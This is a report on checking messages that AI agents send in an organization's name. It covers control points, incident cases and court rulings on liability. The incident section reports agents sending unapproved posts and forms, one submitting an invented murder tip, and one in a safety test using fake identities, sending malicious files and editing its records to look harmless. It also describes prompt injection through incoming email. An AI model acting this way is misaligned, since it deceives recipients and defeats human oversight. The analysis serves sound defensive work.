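# Reviewing the messages AI agents send in an organization's name

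## How an agent's message leaves an organization, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can search a company's files, change a customer record, or write and send an email. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out using the agent's tools, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Organizations connect these agents to email accounts, chat systems and web forms, so software now writes part of their correspondence.

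An outbound message is anything an agent sends that the recipient will take as coming from the organization, such as a reply to a customer, a letter to a supplier, a filing with a tax office, or a post to the organization's own staff. Recipients often cannot tell that software wrote the message. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

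Some agents only draft messages, which don't leave the organization until a person sends them. Other agents send messages themselves, so a message leaves unless something stops it. Other arrangements fall between these two. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a range from a person approving every action to a person only observing, with audits afterwards.

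A setting may determine which arrangement a company has. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but that agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Six of the 30 products in the index can start on an event such as a new email and finish the task with no human involvement. AgentMail, which sells email accounts for agents, suggests either holding drafts for review or copying a manager on everything the agent sends. A copied manager receives the message at about the same time as the customer, too late to stop it.

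### An example in numbers

Suppose a company's agents send 2,000 messages a day, of which 10 should not go out. One might quote the wrong price, and another might contain somebody else's medical details. These figures are invented for arithmetic.

The base rate, the share of all drafts that are bad, is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%. A control on these messages can fail by a miss, which lets a bad message through, or by a false alarm, which holds a good one. A control that released everything would handle 99.5% of the messages correctly but would catch none of the bad ones, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a control works.

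### The path of a message

An agent's message starts with an instruction from a person or from a trigger such as an incoming email. At this point the organization can decide not to give some tasks to an agent, but it cannot yet know what the agent will write. An incoming email may also contain instructions to the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from four other countries, warns of attackers who hide commands in emails that an agent reads.

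Agents sometimes check with the user before sending a message that someone else has requested. In one test in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a correspondent's email asked for a message to a moving company that the user had never mentioned. Three agent set-ups left the message unsent and went back to the user, in three runs out of three. In another test, a user told an agent not to copy his wife on emails to vendors, and the agent confirmed the rule. Two emails later, it copied her on an email to a tile studio. An agent may not follow an instruction even after confirming it, so only something outside the agent can enforce the rule.

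Next the agent gathers data. Access limits help at this stage because an agent cannot leak a file that it cannot open. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. Access limits cannot prevent an agent from misusing data that it needs for its job, such as by putting one customer's balance in another customer's letter. The agent can also pick up bad source material at this stage. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent answers security questionnaires for a financial institution, found early on that the agent gave inaccurate answers when it used expired documents, according to a case study in the IMDA framework. The company then labeled documents by version and expiry date so that only current ones reached the agent.

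The agent then writes a draft. A mistake found at this stage takes the least effort to fix. Nylas, which sells email tools to software developers, says dealing with a bad draft takes one click.

Next, an automated check, either a rule or a model, examines the draft and passes, holds or blocks it. Rules suit conditions that a program can check exactly. They can restrict recipients to an approved list, take addresses from the original thread so that the model never chooses them, or cap the number of messages (Nylas describes a default of 50 an hour per account). Such rules stop a misaddressed email or a runaway loop, but they don't catch a false sentence sent to the right person. A fixed list also blocks valid messages when the agent's job is to write to strangers, as in sales.

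A second model can check the meaning of a draft. Cyber Sierra uses one to judge whether each answer addresses the question and is supported by the retrieved evidence, and the system abandons an answer that fails three times. Anomaly detection flags a message that differs from what the agent normally sends to that kind of recipient. It may catch a refund ten times the usual size, but it will probably miss an error the agent makes every day, because that error has become part of the normal pattern. No automated check can compare a draft with a fact that nobody has written down, such as a manager's agreement on the phone yesterday to drop a claim.

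Somebody must also decide which drafts a person reviews before they are sent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. The guide classifies sending an email as irreversible, so an agent that only sends email must escalate every draft, whatever its cost or probability of success. The escalation rate, the share of drafts that go to a person, is therefore 100%, and all 2,000 messages in the example wait for review.

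AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, argues against reviewing everything because doing so "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends sorting actions by risk, with external communications in a stricter tier. It also advises using fixed logic to do the sorting, because a language model that reads the same hostile email as the agent could be manipulated into marking the reply low-risk. That advice seems right, but not every system follows it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the activity log of a company email agent in which a language model judged, correctly in that case, whether the condition for asking a person had been met.

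Held drafts go to an approval queue, where a person approves, edits or rejects them. In that same log, the reviewer was the employee who had requested the email, and their response was to change the event date to October 31. People are well suited to this kind of correction because they may know things that aren't in any file. The log's next entry is a new call to the model to generate the email, so the correction produced a new draft, which could contain a new mistake. Approval of the first draft would not show that the second was correct.

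Reviewers can judge only what they see on the screen. AWS lists showing them only the proposed action, without the data sources or likely consequences, as one of the common mistakes that turn review into a formality. AWS also advises that the system normally block an action if no reviewer responds in time.

Three terms describe how the human step fails:

- Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have led to rejection.
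- Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

Even a rested, conscientious reviewer can trust the software too much and rubber-stamp its drafts, and this is hard to detect from the outside. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, since a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. But at a base rate of 0.5%, a perfect reviewer of all 2,000 drafts would intervene only 10 times, which is also a low rate and close to the zero interventions of a reviewer who read nothing. The organization can tell the two apart more quickly with a planted error, a known bad item slipped into the queue to see whether reviewers catch it.

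After release, the system sends the message and archives it. Without an archive, nobody can establish later what went out and who approved it, though archiving does not prevent a bad message from being sent. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the decision, and the times of both the request and the response. If the approval came four seconds after the request, it is hard to argue that the reviewer read the message. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the entries appear under the agent's legitimate identity, which can delay detection.

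The last point at which messages can be checked is after sending, when a person reads a sample of them. If someone at the example company reads 100 of the day's 2,000 messages, chosen at random, the sample will contain an average of 0.5 bad messages, and on about 60% of days it will contain none. The chance of finding none over five working days is roughly 8%. Sampling is therefore a fair way to learn that an agent has a problem, but it is unlikely to find a particular letter. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, relies on audits every two weeks for the simplest 60% of its internal IT tickets, on the grounds that it can reverse every action in that group, which is not true of a promise sent by email.

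### Why a sent message rarely comes back

Sending an email puts a copy on a system that the recipient's organization controls. If the sender and recipient work in the same organization, the sender keeps some control over that copy. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that its recall feature deletes the original from colleagues' mailboxes, by default even after they have read it, and keeps trying for up to 24 hours. It does not delete copies that a recipient forwarded manually.

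Until recently, Exchange Online could not recall messages sent to another organization. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced this feature for rollout from mid-August 2026, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) called it the answer to a major customer request. It is off by default and works only if the recipient's administrators have added the sender's organization to a list. A bank and its subsidiary may well list each other, but a court seems unlikely to list the companies that write to it.

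The other remedy is to wait before sending. Gmail users can choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns staff and students that they cannot recall an email once the delay has passed. The feature suits a person who notices a slip just after clicking, but when an agent sends a message, nobody has clicked and probably nobody is looking. The example company sends a message about every 14 seconds over an eight-hour day, so a 30-second delay holds about two messages at any moment. That is enough time for software to examine them, but realistically not for a person.

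A company could build a longer delay into its own sending system. A ten-minute delay would hold about 40 messages, enough for a check to notice the same wrong price in a dozen of them and stop the batch. The delay would help catch one false statement in a single plausible letter only if someone read the letter before it went out. Customers in a live chat would not put up with the wait.

### Three kinds of recipient

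How much harm a false statement does depends on who reads it. If an agent posts the wrong leave policy or server setting internally, employees follow it, and they have some reason to, since it came through the company's own channel. But the organization can recall the message, post a correction and reach everyone affected. Perhaps for that reason, companies tend to check internal agents less. Stability Solutions, another firm in IMDA's case studies, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible. For its first public-facing agent, it prepared a restricted set of data and had employees vet what outsiders typed before the agent saw it. The weakness of checking internal agents less is that an employee who repeats an agent's mistaken advice to a customer sends it outside the organization, bypassing every check on outbound email.

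Outside parties, such as customers, suppliers and job applicants, rely on what a company promises them. A customer who reads that a refund is coming may cancel a complaint or spend the money, and the company then has to honor the promise or dispute it, possibly before a court that holds the company to its agent's words. Nylas would let agents send order confirmations and scheduling replies on their own, but would keep a person involved in anything that commits the company to money, contracts or legal positions. This division is sensible, but it is not always clear in advance which messages need a person, because a routine status reply becomes a commitment as soon as it names a delivery date. Disclosing a customer's file to a stranger is worse than making a mistaken promise in one respect, because the company cannot undo the disclosure by paying for it.

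Authorities are regulators, courts, police forces and other public bodies that receive a message. They may treat an inaccuracy as an offence, depending on the statute and on what the sender knew, and a later correction does not necessarily cancel the first version. They also act on what they receive, by opening an inquiry or granting a benefit. Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that filled in social assistance applications for citizens, and IMDA reports that in a significant number of cases the agent included irrelevant personal details. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it had. A check for accuracy would have let those applications through, because a detail can be accurate but irrelevant.

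## Incident reports: messages agents sent that should have been stopped

Most public knowledge of bad agent messages comes from single cases, which come to light through a leak, a complaint or a disclosure by the company itself. The messages in these cases went wrong in five ways:

- Wrong recipient: the message reached somebody the agent's user did not mean to write to.
- Invented fact: the agent stated something false that no source supported.
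- Disclosure: the message contained real information that the recipient should not have had.
- Unauthorized sending: the agent sent something that nobody had approved or asked it to send.
- Outside manipulation: an outsider got the agent to send a message that served the outsider's purposes.

One message can go wrong in several of these ways at once.

### Staff

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent did so, then posted its answer on the forum. The news site The Information, which broke the story after seeing Meta's incident report, wrote that the agent posted without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer should have seen the answer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The advice was also wrong. An employee followed it,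 and for almost two hours Meta staff had access to company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta classed the event as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

The agent could post to the forum without approval. A software rule could have limited its replies to the engineer who consulted it. The advice would still have been wrong, and the engineer might have passed it on anyway, but a person would have had to decide to do so. It is less clear that an approval step would have stopped the post, because an engineer who asks an agent to analyze a question may not know the answer and could easily have approved a plausible one.

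Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by checking further. Clayton also pointed out that a footer identified the author as a bot, and that the employee's own reply on the thread showed they knew this. The defense is partly fair, since the agent did not change any permissions itself. But the employee relied on the message despite the label, so labeling was not enough to protect the reader.

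Meta's internal report mentioned additional, unspecified issues that led to the breach, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. A source also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or that the data had become public. The known harm is therefore two hours of exposure and the work of dealing with it, and the forum post was only partly responsible.

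In the other internal case, an agent called Grok Bot posted the bank balances and spending details of Shane Mac, a chief executive and technology investor, in his company's Slack chat. Mac had connected the agent to his bank account. Business Insider covered the case in October 2026. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, linked the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. When agents share a computer, one that posts to colleagues may be able to read data that another has fetched.

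Keeping the personal agent and its data on a separate machine would have helped Mac, but an accuracy check would not, because the figures were his real ones. A rule that holds any post containing a bank balance might also have worked in a general company channel, though in a finance department it would constantly hold legitimate messages. The known harm was embarrassment, as the title of Tangermann (2026), *Man Says He Was Mortified*, indicates. Mac could delete the post, but his colleagues had already read it.

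### Outside parties

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, used an AI agent to answer support emails. In April 2025, a customer noticed that logging in on one computer logged him out on another, and wrote to ask why. The agent, which signed itself "Sam", replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security measure. Cursor had no such policy. The customer posted the reply on Reddit, where other users took it as official and some said they were canceling. Within hours, Cursor wrote on Reddit that the answer was wrong. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized and said that the customer had received a refund and that Cursor would label future AI-written support emails.

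Customers discovered this error, and only because the answer annoyed them enough to discuss it in public. The email neatly explained what the customer was seeing. It was also polite and went to the right person, so a check on tone or recipient would have passed it. An evidence check like Cyber Sierra's should have held it, since no document could have supported a policy that did not exist. A support employee would probably have caught it too.

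Cursor responded by labeling AI messages, but the Meta case suggests that readers may rely on a labeled message anyway. A label also doesn't necessarily free a company from responsibility for what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tested agents with a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone,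 it created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service, to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the people it had contacted.

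The behavior took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. The team had detected an anomaly in the route the data took, not in anything the agent had written. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation. If the agent had sent everything over an ordinary connection, the messages might have gone unnoticed for longer.

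When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Organizations that check messages after they are sent can therefore rely on an archive only if the agent cannot change it.

A company's email agent works under different conditions. OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, told The Guardian that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. But it sometimes went beyond that scope even with the correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting or deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier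 models. Companies probably still face the risk that an agent with a hard task and an open channel will write to people nobody had mentioned.

Outsiders can also use a company's agent against third parties. In 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire, a Belgian security researcher, found that people could induce customer-service bots to send fraudulent mail from the companies' own addresses. A recipient who checks the sender's address will find that it is genuine, and software that authenticates the sending domain will probably pass the message too, because the company's system did send it. The finding shows that the attack is possible, but not how often criminals use it. Tests of manipulation through incoming mail are a better guide to how susceptible agents are.

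Another story deserves less weight because it rests on a single post on X. In November 2025 Sridhar Vembu, a founder of the software company Zoho, wrote that a startup founder had emailed him to ask whether Zoho would buy the startup. The email named another interested company and the price it was offering. A second email then came from the startup's "browser AI agent", which apologized for disclosing confidential information. Vembu did not name the startup. The agent may not have written the first email, and a founder who wants a higher price has a reason to mention a rival bid. If the story is accurate, the apology was a second bad message, because it confirmed that the information was confidential.

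### Authorities

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, indicating that the sender might have information about one of the murders listed there. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, described the tip as an invented eyewitness account. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

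The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model submitted it. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The tip did little direct harm, but Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the delay angered the police. The department publicly demanded that technology companies stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

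The problem began with the instruction, because an agent that invents and performs tasks on random live webpages will eventually reach a form that somebody reads. Either a list of permitted sites or a block on submitting forms would have prevented the tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic took the broader step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

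The tip was not an isolated event. One of the four categories of behavior in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Fortune described a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior in its report to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. That may well reduce the number of such messages, but stopping them would still depend on the agent itself. Giving the agent no means of submitting forms to an authority would be safer.

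Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which is reasonable, but impact is a poor measure of how well the controls worked. The tip did little damage because the website recorded it as spam. If it had reached a detective, somebody might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. Similarly, the malicious code in AISI's test did little damage because a maintainer refused it. In both cases, the recipient blocked what the sender's controls should have stopped.

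The tip to the police read as if a member of the public had written it, and AISI's agent used made-up identities, so neither the police nor the people AISI's agent contacted would have recognized the messages as coming from an organization. Strictly, these messages were not sent in an organization's name, but they are relevant because the same access that lets an agent write as its company can let it write as somebody else. A company that searches its agents' sent messages for its own name will not find messages like these.

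### Which control fits which failure

The table sorts the cases by what went wrong. Several appear more than once.

| Failure | Cases | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Meta's forum post; Mac's bank balances | A rule that fixes where the agent can post |
| Invented fact | Cursor's one-device policy; the Philadelphia tip; the fake identities in AISI's test | A check of each statement against written sources |
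| Disclosure | Mac's bank balances; the rival takeover bid (anecdote) | Limits on what data the agent can read |
| Unauthorized sending | Meta's forum post; the Philadelphia tip; the government forms; the messages in AISI's test | A block on sending until a person approves |
| Outside manipulation | The customer-service bots that De Ceukelaire examined | Fixed recipients, and fixed wording for replies to strangers |

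Meta's forum post also contained false advice, but the published accounts do not establish whether the agent invented it or misread a real source. The difference matters when choosing a control, because a check against written sources can catch an invention but not an error in the source.

Unauthorized sending has the most entries, and it may be the easiest failure to prevent, because a block on sending works whatever the message contains. The result then depends on the person who approves messages, and the cases differ greatly in what that person would have needed to know. A few seconds of real attention would have been enough to see that a chief executive's bank balance did not belong in the Slack post. The same is true of the police tip, if the approver knew that it was written by software, which had witnessed nothing.

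Cursor's email needed a reviewer who knew the company's policies. Meta's technical advice may have needed someone to test it, which takes longer than reading it and which an approval button does not encourage. In the takeover story, perhaps only the founder knew which discussions were confidential. A reviewer who receives all of an organization's drafts would therefore do well with the bank balances but perhaps badly with the technical advice, even after reading every word.

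How soon the sender found out depended a good deal on what the recipients did. Cursor learned of its error within hours because customers complained publicly. Meta's wrong advice set off a security alert, and the exposure ended in under two hours. The police tip produced no reaction, and its recipient did not hear of it for 81 days. Authorities file or discard many messages without replying, so a company cannot take their silence as a sign that its agents' filings are correct.

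### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Incident reports don't show how often agents send bad messages, because they give neither the number of bad messages nor the total number sent. Suppose that agents sent 100 million messages last year and the public heard about five bad ones. Those five cases are consistent with very different rates. If every bad message became public, the rate would be 1 in 20 million. If only one in 10,000 became public, there were 50,000 bad messages, and the rate would be 1 in 2,000.

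The share of bad messages that becomes public is probably small and certainly not random. The example company of the previous section, with its 10 bad messages a day, would send 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. Most would be wrong prices and misdirected replies, which no newspaper would print. Newspapers are much more likely to report a false murder tip or a chief executive's bank balance. Publication also depends on someone disclosing the message. Mac spoke about his own data, Cursor's customers posted its email themselves, and Meta's case was leaked. A customer who receives a stranger's medical details may tell only the company, which has little reason to announce it.

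Several of the best-documented cases come from AI developers and government testers, who record what their agents do and publish some of the failures. Even they can miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a rare account of how an organization searches those records, although it concerns break-ins to outside systems rather than messages. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator.

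Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is about one incident in 120 million transcripts, but the rate means very little because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. It also depends on how severe an incident must be to count. A month later, Anthropic published the cases that include the Philadelphia tip and described them as significantly less severe.

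AISI's test has a known number of runs, so the rate of unsanctioned actions can be calculated. Agents took such actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3%). These percentages come from one hard exercise with open internet access and the filters switched off, and AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

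Even within the test, the 43 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Bad behavior in one run could therefore make it more likely in the next. The same events are also counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident, depending on who is counting.

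Public databases of AI incidents inherit all these problems and can add errors of their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents from press coverage. Its entry on the Meta case, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated and lists "Meta's OpenClaw" among the systems involved. But OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform, and Meta's spokesperson had said only that the company's own agent was similar to it. A count based on such entries is a noisy measure of press coverage.

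Incident reports are also a poor way to compare controls, because they leave out the messages that controls stopped. If an approval queue had caught the false tip on July 18, there would have been no story. Even if seven companies with approval queues had made the news for bad messages, that would not show that queues don't work, since nobody knows how many messages those queues had stopped. A report can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes which control was missing when it happened.

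A company that wants to know its own rate of bad messages has to read a random sample of its archive. If it reads 600 messages and finds no bad ones, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, provided its readers can recognize a bad message.

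## Court rulings and statutes on who answers for an agent's message

An organization may try to disown a message that its agent should not have sent. Whether it can do so depends on the legal claim the recipient brings, so this section uses the same example for each claim. A customer of the example company asks for a refund on a $900 bicycle after the 30-day return period has ended. The company's agent replies by email that the company has approved the refund and will pay within ten days. Nobody at the company approved it, and the agent's instructions forbid late refunds. The company refuses to pay.

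The customer could argue that the refund email created a contract, that the company was careless in what it told them, or that it broke consumer-protection law. Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, could apply only if the agent had also accused someone, for example by blaming the refund on a named supplier's fraud.

### Whether the promise is a contract

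A company's representative has actual authority to make a promise if the company has given permission, and apparent authority if the company led others to believe it had. The bicycle agent has no actual authority to grant late refunds, but the company gave it the support address and the job of answering refund requests. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that this is enough for apparent authority, because customers cannot tell which of a chatbot's promises the company has authorized.

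Strictly speaking, software cannot hold either kind of authority. In common law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for somebody else and owes them duties. A program can do neither, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Courts treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, quotes a British Columbia judge's summary: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." In 1972 a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

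In practice, the two approaches lead to similar results. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) treats a chatbot as an instrumentality that can bind the company if customers could reasonably see it that way, and compares this test to apparent authority. An email offering a $900 refund on a $900 bicycle, sent from the address that handles refunds, would probably pass.

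In the United States, a contract can be formed without human review. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Section 14, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions* gives in full, allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. California has the same rule, as FindLaw shows. But section 14 does not make every automated message binding, because it leaves the terms to ordinary contract law.

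The bicycle customer could still lose under ordinary contract law. In common-law countries, a promise normally binds only if the recipient gives something in return, and this customer has already paid and offers nothing new. There would be an exchange if the agent had asked for the bicycle back or the customer had agreed to drop a complaint.

Robert Brown, a customer of Choice Home Warranty, had a better case. According to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Brown asked in the company's online chat for $3,000 to replace a failing air conditioner himself, and his request was accepted. He then learned that he had been chatting with an AI system, and the company refused to pay. By his account, the warranty allowed repair, replacement or payment, so he was giving up the first two in exchange for the money. The company paid after KSL contacted it, so no court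 had to decide the dispute.

A company can also argue that the promise was a mistake, but this generally works only if the other side knew, or in some courts should have known, of the mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied that rule to trades between computer programs. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had left the market almost empty, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known or intended when writing the program and up to the time of the trades. It rejected the mistake argument because the programmer had set the extreme price as a fallback for missing market data, not to exploit anybody's error.

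That test suits programs that do exactly what their code prescribes, as the judges stressed the programs in that case did, but it fits a language model badly because nobody who built the bicycle agent chose the words of the refund email. If the customer is a person, a court can instead ask what the customer knew. Someone offered a $9,000 refund on a $900 bicycle must realize that something has gone wrong. Hinojosa describes a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer an 80% discount, then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds. The story comes from a social media post, but if it is true, that customer would struggle to claim they honestly believed the business meant to offer the discount.

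### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer may recover money lost by relying on a careless statement, even without a contract. The best-known ruling on such a claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. A representative of the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

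The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. It found all of them:

- Duty of care: Air Canada owed one to Moffatt as its customer.
- Untrue statement: the airline did not accept applications after travel.
- Negligence: Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Reasonable reliance: Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
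- Loss: Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The case became famous for the phrase "a separate legal entity", which is how the tribunal member described Air Canada's position on its chatbot. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. This would have been a surprising argument even about a human employee, since companies regularly answer for what their employees tell customers. The tribunal rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. Relying on an agent's email seems at least as reasonable as relying on a website chatbot, because the email comes from the company's own address and answers one customer's question.

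The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what it calculated Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages are C$20 too low on the decision's own figures, because two of its calculations are each off by C$10.

The ruling is a weak precedent. It is a small-claims decision that binds no court, and Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and rather superficially analyzed. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied on terms in its tariff without filing them, and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman regrets that the tribunal did not explain what made Air Canada negligent, and adds that the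 chatbot reportedly did not use AI. The ruling is therefore better evidence of how one poorly argued defense failed than of how much care the law requires.

The bicycle customer's claim depends on the fifth element. Damages for misrepresentation put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, so a customer who only read the email and felt pleased has lost nothing. But if the customer missed the deadline for disputing the card payment because the refund seemed settled, the email may have cost them $900.

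### The promise in Hangzhou

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China published a ruling that seems to reach the opposite conclusion. A user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the chatbot then generated messages defending the information, promising 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting a lawsuit in that same court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. Neither side appealed.

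CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) gives three reasons why a chatbot's promise to pay compensation was not binding. First, AI has no legal status in China and cannot declare an intention of its own. Second, the court could not attribute the promise to the provider, which had not used the chatbot to convey such a decision. Third, the user could not reasonably rely on such output as the provider's commitment.

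The first reason does little to distinguish the cases, because Air Canada's chatbot had no legal status either. The outcome depends on whether the words count as the company's. The software's role is a better test of this than the subject of its statements. Air Canada offered its chatbot to customers as a source of information about its services, while nothing suggests that the Chinese provider had set up its chatbot to settle claims. Subject would separate the Air Canada chatbot's statements about the airline's own fares from the Chinese chatbot's wrong information about somebody else's university, but not from its promise, which concerned the provider's own money. Judged by role, the bicycle agent belongs with Air Canada's chatbot, because the company assigned it to answer refund requests.

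The two cases also involved different claims. Moffatt won compensation for a loss rather than enforcement of a promise, while the Hangzhou court emphasized that the user had suffered no actual harm. The user's separate claim over the false information failed because the provider had taken enough care. It had displayed conspicuous notices that the content came from AI and shown the court several layers of safeguards.

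Some conflict remains because the Hangzhou court thought the uncertainty of AI output made it unreasonable to treat the promise as binding, and a seller could make the same argument about its refund agent. It is hard to tell how well that argument would succeed in China, because the court tied its finding on attribution to the specific circumstances and had not released the full judgment when CTILS published its account in February 2026.

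### Consumer-protection law and defamation

A German court took the opposite view of how people read AI output. In April 2025 the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, answered three questions by calling the company's two managing directors medical specialists. Both are doctors, but neither had completed specialist training, and two of the specialist titles the chatbot used do not exist. A consumer association sued, and on May 12, 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making these claims.

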